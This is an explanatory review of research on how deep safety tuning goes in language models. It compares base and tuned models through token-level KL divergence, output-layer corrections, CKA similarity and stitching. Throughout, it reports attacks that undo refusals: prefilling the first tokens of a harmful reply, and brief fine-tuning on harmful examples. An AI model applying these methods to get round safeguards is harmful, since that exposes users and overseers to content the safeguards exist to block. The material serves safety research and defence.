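# What compatibility between base and safety-tuned models shows about the depth of alignment

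## Base models, safety tuning and the meanings of "shallow"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from the text before it. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers train the network on trillions of tokens of text to produce a base model. The base model continues text fluently but has not been trained to act as an assistant or to refuse anything. Developers then train a copy of the base model on far less material to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. The result is a safety-tuned model.

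How much of the base model survives safety tuning affects how easily someone can undo the tuning. If tuning leaves the base model's internal mechanisms intact and only adds a habit of refusing, anyone who can remove that habit gets a model that will help with whatever the base model would have helped with. If tuning has rebuilt some of those mechanisms, its effects should be harder to remove. Researchers usually frame this as the question of whether safety training is "shallow", a word that covers at least three different properties.

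### How developers tune a base model

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. It trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on example conversations. For safety, the conversations pair harmful requests with refusals, and training raises the probability of each token in the refusals.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of safety evaluation, describes the standard pipeline. Developers collect judgements about which of two replies is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher predicted rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

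Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of replies, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the starting model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, builds these pairs by having the model answer each harmful prompt several times. A prompt yields a pair when the model has produced both a refusal (chosen) and an unsafe answer (rejected).

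Developers often chain these methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such chain in full, because the Allen Institute for AI released every intermediate checkpoint of its Olmo 3 models. The institute pretrained the models, then applied supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards often based on things a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is right. Most of this training had little to do with safety. Comparing a base model with its final version therefore captures everything that tuning changed, including chat manners and mathematical skill as well as refusal.

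Base models are also less raw than their name suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in a late stage of base training. Base models also differ in how often they refuse. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) tested two base models on 100 harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 4% and Qwen2.5-7B refused 40%. After they fine-tuned both models on refusals, the rates were 99 to 100%, so similar final rates can reflect very different amounts of change.

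### One harmful prompt, two models

One example from Sharma and Trivedi is a request for the business plan of a fake charity whose founder pockets the donations. They gave it to the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The request first goes into a chat template, a fixed wrapper of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Both models can receive exactly the same wrapped text, which lets researchers compare them token by token. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes through the layers in order. A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "charity" can take account of "fake". Its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network) then transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks add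 their output to the existing vector. Leaving out some rescaling, with h as the vector that enters the layer:

h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next layer starts from h″. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value for a token at a given layer is an activation. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each block computes, stay fixed once training ends. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it and repeats.

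The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B receive the same tokens, so any difference between their responses must come from their weights. The tuned model opens with "I'm sorry" and calls the scheme illegal, while the base model opens with "To outline a business model" and proposes first identifying the people most likely to donate. This difference arises somewhere in the models' 28 layers. At every layer, the two models' vectors have the same number of dimensions, so they can be compared or swapped.

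### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that tuning adds little to a nearly finished model got its name and standard wording from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to this superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" in conversation with people. On this view, the base model can already write like a helpful assistant and like many other kinds of writer, and tuning selects the assistant.

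If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and replies, without any reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in 43% of comparisons. There was much less evidence on safety. Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious. The tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when that intent was implicit.

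Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that performance on reasoning tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning examples, and that a suitably tuned model can take in new knowledge. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

Part of this dispute is about definitions. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters of the hypothesis had offered three seemingly unrelated kinds of evidence: that adaptation takes few examples, that it changes few weights, or that a good prompt is enough on its own. The paper instead defines the hypothesis in terms of program length. Let C(T, δ | θ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, given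 access to a model's weights θ. The hypothesis then says that for many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program, a short one is enough once the pretrained weights are available.

The minimum program length is uncomputable, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated upper bounds for mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs of about 151 kilobytes adapted models to strong performance on some of these tasks. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. On this account, tuning makes a substantial difference because it lets much shorter programs reach abilities the model already has.

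They did not test refusal. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) did test safety, by giving base models only the part of tuning that restyles token choices. This part was enough on the paper's measures of safety and toxicity, but it left a gap on school mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness. Refusal may therefore be among the more superficial things that tuning teaches. However, none of these results shows where in the network the change occurs, and even a 151-kilobyte file can hold small adjustments to every layer.

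### Three meanings of depth

Token depth is how far into a reply tuning changes the model's choice of words. This is what Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, mean by "shallow": tuning has mainly altered the first few tokens, enough to get a refusal started. They illustrate the extreme case with a little arithmetic. For a request x and a harmful reply whose first token is h₁,

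P(harmful reply | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of reply | x, h₁)

Tuning can push the first factor to 0 and leave the second at 1. The product is then 0, so the model looks perfectly safe in an ordinary test. But if someone can write the first token for the model, it will produce the rest of the harmful response.

Layer depth refers to position in the network rather than in the reply. It can mean how far through the layers the effect of tuning sits, or how far through them someone can still undo it, and the two can differ. Suppose a tuned model stops refusing once researchers replace its activations at layer 10 with the base model's. Sharma and Trivedi note two possible explanations. Tuning may have made its change within the first ten layers, or it may also have changed later layers, which cannot overcome the activations they receive.

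Resistance to later training is how much further training it takes to remove the behaviour. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-tuned model from Meta, on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Six weight updates raised the model's rate of harmful replies on a separate test set from 1.5% to 87.9%.

A model can be shallow in one of these senses and deep in another. For example, the model whose tuning changed only the first token is as shallow in tokens as a model can be, but recognising a harmful request and suppressing that token might involve changed weights in every layer.

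Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model went on to give harmful replies 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%, so the retrained model's refusals were deeper in tokens. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break them, though in several cases less completely than before. Showing that refusals are deep in tokens therefore does not show that they are durable, and the same caution applies to evidence about layers. Ulurmak and Kurban accept that researchers have found localised components for refusal in particular models, but they deny that this makes safety as a whole an appended filter.

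### Compatibility, and why some of it comes free

Compatibility between a base model and its tuned copy comes down to three questions that experiments can answer:

- Are their representations similar? Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs.
- Are their activations usable by each other? Stitching tests this by running the early layers of one model into the later layers of the other.
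- Can their weights be blended? Researchers form θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_tuned for values of λ between 0 and 1, and check whether the loss, a measure of prediction error, rises along the way.

Two models can do well on one test and still fail another. CKA ignores the order of the coordinates in a vector, which *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) gives as the reason it is popular for comparing separately built models. Two networks could therefore score as similar even if the thousandth number in each vector meant something different in each network. Neither network could then use the other's activations directly, and averaging their weights would probably produce a useless model.

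Shared ancestry largely removes that obstacle. The tuned model starts with the base model's coordinates and usually moves away in small steps, and both RLHF and DPO include a pull back towards the start. Some compatibility is therefore expected even before considering safety. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured this effect in image classifiers. On chest X-rays, two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights reached CKA scores as high as 0.82, while two networks trained from random weights stayed below 0.05 at every layer measured. Blending the weights of two fine-tuned networks met no performance barrier, but blending two networks trained from scratch did, even when both had started from the same random weights, so the difference came from the shared pretraining.

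In language models the effect is regular enough to help detect whether one model derives from another. *REEF* (2024) uses CKA for this purpose and reports scores above 0.95 between Llama-2-7B and models derived from it, including the chat version and Code Llama, which Meta had retrained for programming. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by the tokens their activations point towards, finds an overlap of 0.81 between the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, against an average of 0.22 for unrelated models. *REEF*'s absolute scores may be too high, since it uses 200 text samples and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* shows that CKA can greatly overstate similarity when samples are few and vectors long. But because Code Llama scores above 0.95 as the chat version does, a score that high is not evidence that safety training in particular is shallow.

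Starting from the same pretrained model does not guarantee compatibility either. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can end up in several separate regions of low loss, with higher loss between them. Sharma and Trivedi add that tuning does not train the later layers to process the base model's activations, so a model stitched together from the two could just as well have produced gibberish.

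The useful things to measure are therefore how compatible the two models are and at which layers compatibility drops. Neyshabur and colleagues found the kind of pattern to look for when they compared a network fine-tuned on chest X-rays with its pretrained parent. CKA fell from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.05 in the last group of layers, about the level of two networks with no pretraining in common. For safety training, the most informative comparison would be with a second copy of the same base model, tuned equally hard for some other purpose.

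## How many tokens of a reply safety tuning changes

The claim that safety tuning is shallow rests mainly on comparisons of model outputs. Researchers give a base model and its tuned copy the same request and the same partly written reply, then compare the probabilities each assigns to every possible next token. Repeating this at each position in the reply shows where tuning changed those probabilities.

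### Measuring the difference at each position

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position k of a reply y to a request x, it is

KL(k) = Σᵥ P_tuned(v | x, y_<k) × ln [P_tuned(v | x, y_<k) / P_base(v | x, y_<k)]

where y_<k stands for the tokens before position k and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. KL is zero when the two models agree exactly. It grows when the tuned model favours tokens to which the base model gives little probability.

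Suppose only three tokens could open the reply to a harmful request: "I" (as in "I cannot"), "To" and "Here". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, and the tuned model gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Then

KL(1) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.30)
= 1.978 − 0.124 − 0.090 ≈ 1.76

Now suppose both models are given several steps of a harmful answer. The base model gives the three likeliest next tokens probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the tuned model gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The KL divergence is then about 0.006. A model with these two KL values would be shallow in tokens, meaning that tuning greatly changed the opening of its reply but had little effect on the continuation.

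The profile also depends on who writes the reply. If the tuned model writes it, the reply is usually a refusal, so the later positions only show how the two models differ in continuing a refusal. To learn whether tuning would interrupt a harmful answer partway through, researchers have to supply the harmful answer themselves.

### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the base and chat versions of two models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, at each token of a set of harmful answers. They took the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of misuse, and had a jailbroken version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of the answers than later on, and most of the total change was in those tokens.

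They also found that a base model gives far fewer harmful replies when its reply is started with a refusal. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions on its own, 14.4% when they started its reply with "I apologize", and 2.1% when they started it with "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. The tuned models almost always open this way. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Training could therefore produce nearly all of the measured safety by making half a dozen tokens more likely.

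Tests that supply the start of a harmful reply mostly support the view that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens. Given ten such tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 51.5% of the time, but the rate then levelled off, reaching only 57.0% with forty. Some of the remaining 43% may reflect a lack of ability rather than resistance, since the base model also falls well short of 100%. Still, if tuning had changed only the opening, the rate might have been higher.

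Later measurements also find that the difference shrinks but doesn't disappear. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, report that the KL between the tuned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B falls from about 1.8 early in the reply to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. A KL of 0.5 is not negligible, since raising one of two possible tokens from 40% to 90% gives a KL of 0.55.

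Part of this difference arises because a tuned model has also learned to chat, format its answers and stop when it has finished. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that the base model favours more than the tuned one when both read harmful material, and found mostly line breaks, brackets and the marker that ends a turn. The number of such tokens fell from 45 at the start of the reply to 35 after fifteen tokens on harmful material, and from 30 to 25 on harmless instructions, so part of the front-loading seems to come from learning to be an assistant. This count paired a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 chat model, so it includes some differences between the two releases. In *EOPSA* (2026), a safety-training method in which a model learns from a teacher, safety-critical tokens accounted for 29.0% of the positions where student and teacher diverged and 48.3% of the total KL. Function words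 and other matters of style made up the rest. These proportions are only a rough guide, since a student and its teacher are not a base and tuned pair, but the same mixture probably affects any raw KL profile.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and tokens that produce larger gradients change the weights more. Bach and colleagues argue that next-token training gives early tokens larger gradients. Every later prediction uses the early tokens as context, so many terms of the loss affect the weights that process them, whereas a late token contributes little beyond its own term. They add that the signal from late positions is diluted as it passes through a longer context.

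The dilution argument is the weaker of the two, because a transformer sends every token through the same number of layers. Both arguments would apply equally to a model trained on recipes, so they can explain a general bias towards early tokens but not why safety in particular should depend on them.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a reason specific to refusals why safety tuning mainly changes the opening tokens. The base model can already complete a refusal once it has begun. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the gradient is −0.98. If it gives "request" a probability of 0.99 after "I cannot fulfil your", the gradient there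 is −0.01, about a hundred times smaller in magnitude. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, assuming that after some point in the reply the base model gives each next token a probability close to 1.

Real models meet that assumption only loosely. On 256 harmful instructions paired with refusals, the probability that base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues regard this as high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would work equally well. Even so, the gradient at p = 0.5 is −0.5, weaker than at the opening but far from zero. The mechanism therefore predicts that training will mostly change the first tokens but also change later ones, much as the measured profiles show.

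The training material also affects how many tokens safety tuning changes. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example replies have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, the model is rewarded for replies it wrote itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover. Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that the training signal concentrates on the positions where a reply's harmfulness is decided and vanishes after them. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that preference data have the same bias, since the difference between a preferred reply and a rejected one often lies in the early tokens.

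### How much a new output layer can do

If tuning mostly changes which words the model picks, a change at the very end of the network should be able to reproduce it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* tests this directly. The study froze all the layers of base Llama-2 and trained only a correction to the output matrix W, which turns the last layer's vector h into token scores:

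scores = (W_base + ΔW) h_base

The correction learned to match the next-token probabilities of Llama-2's chat version by minimizing KL divergence. It can change the style of the output but not how the layers combine information from earlier tokens. The study calls whatever such a correction can capture "superficial knowledge".

| Model | Harmful replies | School maths correct | Truthful and informative answers |
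|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base with corrected output matrix | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 80% | 6.6% | 23% |
| Base with corrected output matrix | 0% | 22.6% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0% | 32.4% | 71% |

The correction recovered all of the measured safety and, averaged over the two sizes, 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. Even a prompt with a few worked examples, which changes no weights, cut the 7B model's harmful replies from 66% to 7%.

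The base and chat models differed most in the first ten tokens or so, where the corrected matrix brought KL close to zero. It was much less successful further into the reply. The differences there were smaller but harder to imitate, which the KL curve of a tuned model cannot show. This difficulty suggests that they depend more on what happens inside the layers. In one maths problem, about the cost of some pastries, the corrected model adopted the chat model's orderly style and set up the right sum, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694.

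The correction changes only the output layer, but that layer's matrix in Llama-2-7B contains about 131 million numbers. The evidence on safety is limited because the test requests came from AdvBench, the same collection of harmful requests that supplied 421 of the training questions, and the study did not try disguised requests. The new output layer's success shows that the base model's last layer already holds enough information to separate these harmful requests from ordinary ones, but it doesn't show that the chat model's own tuning works in the same way.

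### Methods that reach later tokens

Small differences between the base and tuned models late in a reply can still carry information about safety. Bach and colleagues forced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to begin its replies with four harmful tokens. At each later step, they lowered the score of every token that the base model favoured more than the tuned one, in proportion to the gap between them. The share of harmful replies fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This intervention only exaggerates differences that tuning had already made, so tuning must have changed the model's predictions beyond the first four tokens in a way that can be used to make replies safer.

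Other researchers have changed the training itself. Qi and colleagues, for example, trained on replies that start harmfully and then recover. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of the training data. Standard DPO shuffles its pairs of replies and keeps the same reference model throughout. Their method sorts the pairs from easy to hard, according to whether the starting model's answer is closer to the safe reply or the unsafe one. It then trains in three stages, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next.

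To measure depth, they took 200 unsafe replies and calculated how far training had suppressed each token:

δ(t) = ln P_before(y_t | x, y_<t) − ln P_after(y_t | x, y_<t)

Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the staged version, averaged over three models of 8 to 9 billion weights. A suppression of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less likely. Some of the increase may come from updating the reference model at each stage, because DPO then keeps the model close to the new reference rather than the original, which lets it drift further.

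Even the lower figure fits poorly with the idea that the effect of ordinary training stops after a few tokens. But unlike KL, δ(t) follows only the tokens of the unsafe reply, and DPO lowers the probability of such replies across their whole text during training. The 200 replies also came from the same collection as the training data, and the starting models were released models from which someone had removed the safety behaviour, not pretrained base models. In a more practical test, in which the researchers supplied a harmful opening, the average attack success rate fell from 45% after standard DPO to 23% after the staged version, a much smaller improvement than the change in suppression might suggest.

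*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models were fine-tuned on 100 examples of reasoning about a request's intent, then trained by reinforcement learning with separate rewards for assessing safety, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning and answer consistent, and offering useful advice. On safety data, KL between the models before and after this training stayed high throughout the response. It stayed low on general data, so a general change of style is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison doesn't separate safety from format, because the training teaches the models to write an explicit safety analysis, and that text alone could keep KL high for many tokens. As in Kumar and colleagues' study, the "base" had already had substantial training after pretraining.

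*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation, then a token that records its decision, then the response. Divergence from the untrained version is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. As Young's result would suggest, the peak moves later when training moves the decision later. Divergence is therefore concentrated on the first few tokens in other models partly because they are taught to decide in their first few words.

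### How later training erodes safety

The same early tokens are involved when further training undoes safety tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the loss and gradients were largest at the first few positions, and the model's predictions there changed most. They then added a penalty that kept the probabilities for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens much less. With the penalty, the rate of harmful replies after fine-tuning was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. Training on harmless data can also weaken safety. Learning to summarise dialogues raised Llama's rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, or to 3.2% with the penalty, though Gemma's rate hardly changed in either case.

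In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a more general cause, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a compressor with limited capacity, which does best on average by fitting its largest dataset first. Pretraining datasets are far larger than alignment datasets. When new training disturbs the model, their theory predicts that its fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, so the model first loses what it learned in alignment. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

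In experiments with three Llama models and three kinds of data, partly tuned models were easier to train back towards an earlier checkpoint than forward to a later one, although some of the gaps were tiny (a loss of 0.1719 against 0.1721). Models that had received more safety training were safer at first, but they lost that safety faster under contrary training and ended up less safe than models that had received less. The decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. This return towards pretrained behaviour was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining.

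Ji and colleagues saw the same rebound in models trained to write positive film reviews, so elasticity is not specific to refusals. Their theory assumes a particular distribution of the data, and they did not follow models through all of pretraining and alignment. A model "returns" to its pretrained state in the sense that it behaves as it did before, but its internal workings may not have gone back too. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* gives some reason to doubt that they do. After fine-tuning had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 0% to 96%, a correction applied only to its output scores brought the rate down to 8%. The compromised model's scores apparently still carried enough information to tell which requests to refuse.

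### Same outputs, different computation

These measurements do not show where in the network safety tuning made its changes. Neither Llama-2-7B-Chat nor the base model with a corrected output matrix gave harmful replies on AdvBench, and their probabilities nearly matched over the first ten tokens, so a KL profile of the opening cannot distinguish them. But the corrected model uses the base model's layers unchanged, while Meta's training could have altered any layer of the chat model.

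A difference in outputs that lasts through the whole reply is just as ambiguous. Every token passes through the same weights, so a change to a single block can shift the model's choices from the first word to the last. Researchers have to compare the base and tuned models' intermediate activations to find where tuning changed the model.

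## What similarity scores show

The usual way to compare two models' activations is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run the base and tuned models on the same n prompts and record one vector per prompt at a given layer, either the last token's activation or an average over tokens. Stacking the vectors gives two matrices, X for the base model and Y for the tuned one, with a row for each prompt and a column for each of the d coordinates. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version of the score is

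CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Each entry of YᵀX measures how closely one coordinate of the tuned model rises and falls with one coordinate of the base model across the prompts. Squaring and adding these entries gives the numerator. The denominator compares each model with itself in the same way, so identical activations score 1. An equivalent method is to measure the similarity of each pair of prompts within each model, then compare the two sets of similarities. CKA is therefore high when prompts that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

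Some changes to the activations do not affect CKA. Subtracting the means removes any constant shift, and multiplying every activation by the same number cancels out. Rotating the whole space preserves the distances between prompts, so CKA does not detect it, though a functional test such as stitching would. The constant shift matters more for safety, because if every test prompt is harmful and tuning adds the same vector to all their activations to push the model towards refusal, CKA is still exactly 1.

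### How a decisive change can leave the score high

Suppose a base model's activations vary along 100 independent directions, each with a variance of 1. Tuning leaves these alone and adds one more, unrelated to the others, which puts harmful prompts at +1 and harmless prompts at −1. With equal numbers of each, the new direction has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Leaving out a factor of n that cancels,

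‖YᵀX‖²_F = 100, ‖XᵀX‖_F = √100 = 10, ‖YᵀY‖_F = √101

CKA = 100 / (10 × √101) = 10/√101 ≈ 0.995

The new direction separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly, and a later layer could use that direction alone to trigger refusals. A change that determines the model's behaviour can therefore still leave a similarity score of 0.995.

CKA depends on how much variance a change involves, regardless of its effect on behaviour. If the new direction put the prompts at +2 and −2, the score would be 0.93, and at +3 and −3 it would be 0.74. If the base model also had one direction with a variance of 100, adding the original +1 and −1 direction would give a score of 0.99995. Replacing only that large direction with an unrelated one of the same size would lower the score to about 0.01, even though the other 100 directions were unchanged.

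Real activations seem to have this problem to some degree. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) measured CKA between neighbouring layers of chat models. On four of five datasets, the score in Llama-2-7B-Chat closely followed changes in the three directions with the most variance, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.95. The correlation on the fifth was 0.41. These comparisons are within one model, but the same formula applies to a base and tuned pair.

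### Criticisms of CKA and replies to them

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) cites two earlier studies of CKA's reliability. Davari and colleagues (2022) studied how the score depends on the distribution and number of samples, and Murphy and colleagues (2024) corrected its bias in finite samples. If two networks' activations are unrelated random numbers with equal variance in every coordinate, this bias makes CKA roughly d/(d + n) instead of near 0, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of prompts. With 4,096 coordinates and 200 prompts, the score is 0.95. With so many coordinates, almost any two prompts look equally unrelated in both networks, so the networks appear to agree. The bias is smaller for real activations, which are concentrated in fewer directions, but a score from a few hundred prompts still needs a correction or a comparison with unrelated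 models.

Usama and Chang defend CKA for testing whether an instruction changes the relations between activations, a purpose for which they regard differences in scale and rotation as a nuisance. They prove that the score falls only with the square of a small change, and treat this as protection against noise. CKA between two halves of data from identical conditions averaged 0.997, so they counted only scores below 0.95 as a change. They then replaced activations in the affected layers and checked that this altered the output. Across 17 models, the share of layers below the threshold had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the change in the model's text.

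These checks make a low score more credible, but they do not help with the example above, where a decisive change leaves the score at 0.995. The same problem affects one of Usama and Chang's conclusions. They compared different system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, within single tuned models. Instructions to adopt a persona pushed CKA below 0.95 in 50% of layers on average, while safety instructions did so in 7%. They conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. Yet a change along a few low-variance directions may be enough for a model to act on, and a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction at every layer.

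Safety instructions and an instruction removing all restrictions also had almost the same CKA profile across layers, with a correlation of 0.997, so the two affect the same layers by similar amounts. CKA doesn't show the direction of a change, so they could still push the activations in opposite directions. The weights were the same throughout, so none of these results measures the effect of safety training.

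### Base and chat models, layer by layer

Few studies report CKA between a base model and its chat version. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) reports it for five pairs, using questions about gender, religion, nationality and race. Some of these questions are ambiguous, meaning that the text does not contain the answer. For these, "Unknown" is correct and naming a group reflects a bias. The table shows the average CKA between matching layers and the share of ambiguous questions on which the base model gave a biased answer and the tuned model chose "Unknown".

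| Base and tuned pair | Average CKA | Biased answers changed to "Unknown", as a share of all ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.991 | 8–11% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 0.981 | 18–28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.973 | 35–46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.972 | 41–58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.941 | 59–73% |

Jeong and colleagues infer from the high scores that tuning mainly makes models abstain and leaves their internal representations largely intact. The scores alone do not support this, since Gemma 2 9B still scores 0.941 even though tuning changed its answer on most of the questions. The five pairs fall in the same order on both measures, so small differences near 1 may be more informative than the scores. But five pairs is a very small sample, and abstaining on an ambiguous question is not the same as refusing a harmful request.

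The scores were lower in later layers, and other comparisons mostly agree. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 in most layers but rose above 12 in the last five. CKA ignores differences in average activations, so it understates how much changed near the output. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) found a sharper break in ALBERT, a much smaller model. The later layers of the fine-tuned model were highly dissimilar to any layer of the original.

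Similarity scores also depend on the test prompts. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B using a different similarity measure. Their activations matched on web text but diverged in later layers on prompts that gave instructions. The pattern varied between models in *PRISM* (2026), which used CKA to study mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning. Granite-3.3 changed most at the output layer on maths problems, whereas Llama-3.1 changed most on web text and Nemotron-H changed across a broad range of later middle layers. Scores measured on ordinary text could therefore miss much of how safety tuning changes a model's activations on harmful prompts.

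*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) did use such prompts, but it measured plain distance instead of CKA. It used 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts to compare models' activations before and after safety training. When refusals were trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and freezes the original weights, activations moved less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks than under full fine-tuning. DPO moved activations less than supervised training on refusals did, and it also improved safety only modestly. How far a model drifts depends on the training method as well as the behaviour it learns.

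### Whether the layers that change most matter most

A large drop in similarity does not show that a layer controls the new behaviour. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the right answer, and confirmed that disrupting the top-ranked connections did more damage than disrupting random ones. The layers that contained the important components were largely not the ones that had changed most.

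Liu and colleagues found a closer link, but between different quantities. They fine-tuned chat models, then restored the original layers a few at a time to see which replacements raised the loss most. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the layers that mattered most tended to be those where CKA between neighbours had been lowest before fine-tuning, with rank correlations of −0.84 to −0.88. The same score from base Llama-2-7B predicted little, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.15. So CKA may help predict where a chat model will change under further training, but this doesn't show that it can identify where the base model changed when it became a chat model.

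Measured drift also includes some chance variation between training runs. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times on the same examples of calling software functions, changing only the random seed. They compared which internal features were active together, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model, but also 0.034 to 0.038 from one another. Models trained with DPO for the same number of steps were 0.032 to 0.036 from the base and 0.030 to 0.033 from one another, so the change was hard to distinguish from the variation between runs. The study did not use CKA or safety training, but public chat models usually come from a single run, so it is unclear how much of their distance from the base model another run would reproduce.

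### Comparing drift on harmful and harmless prompts

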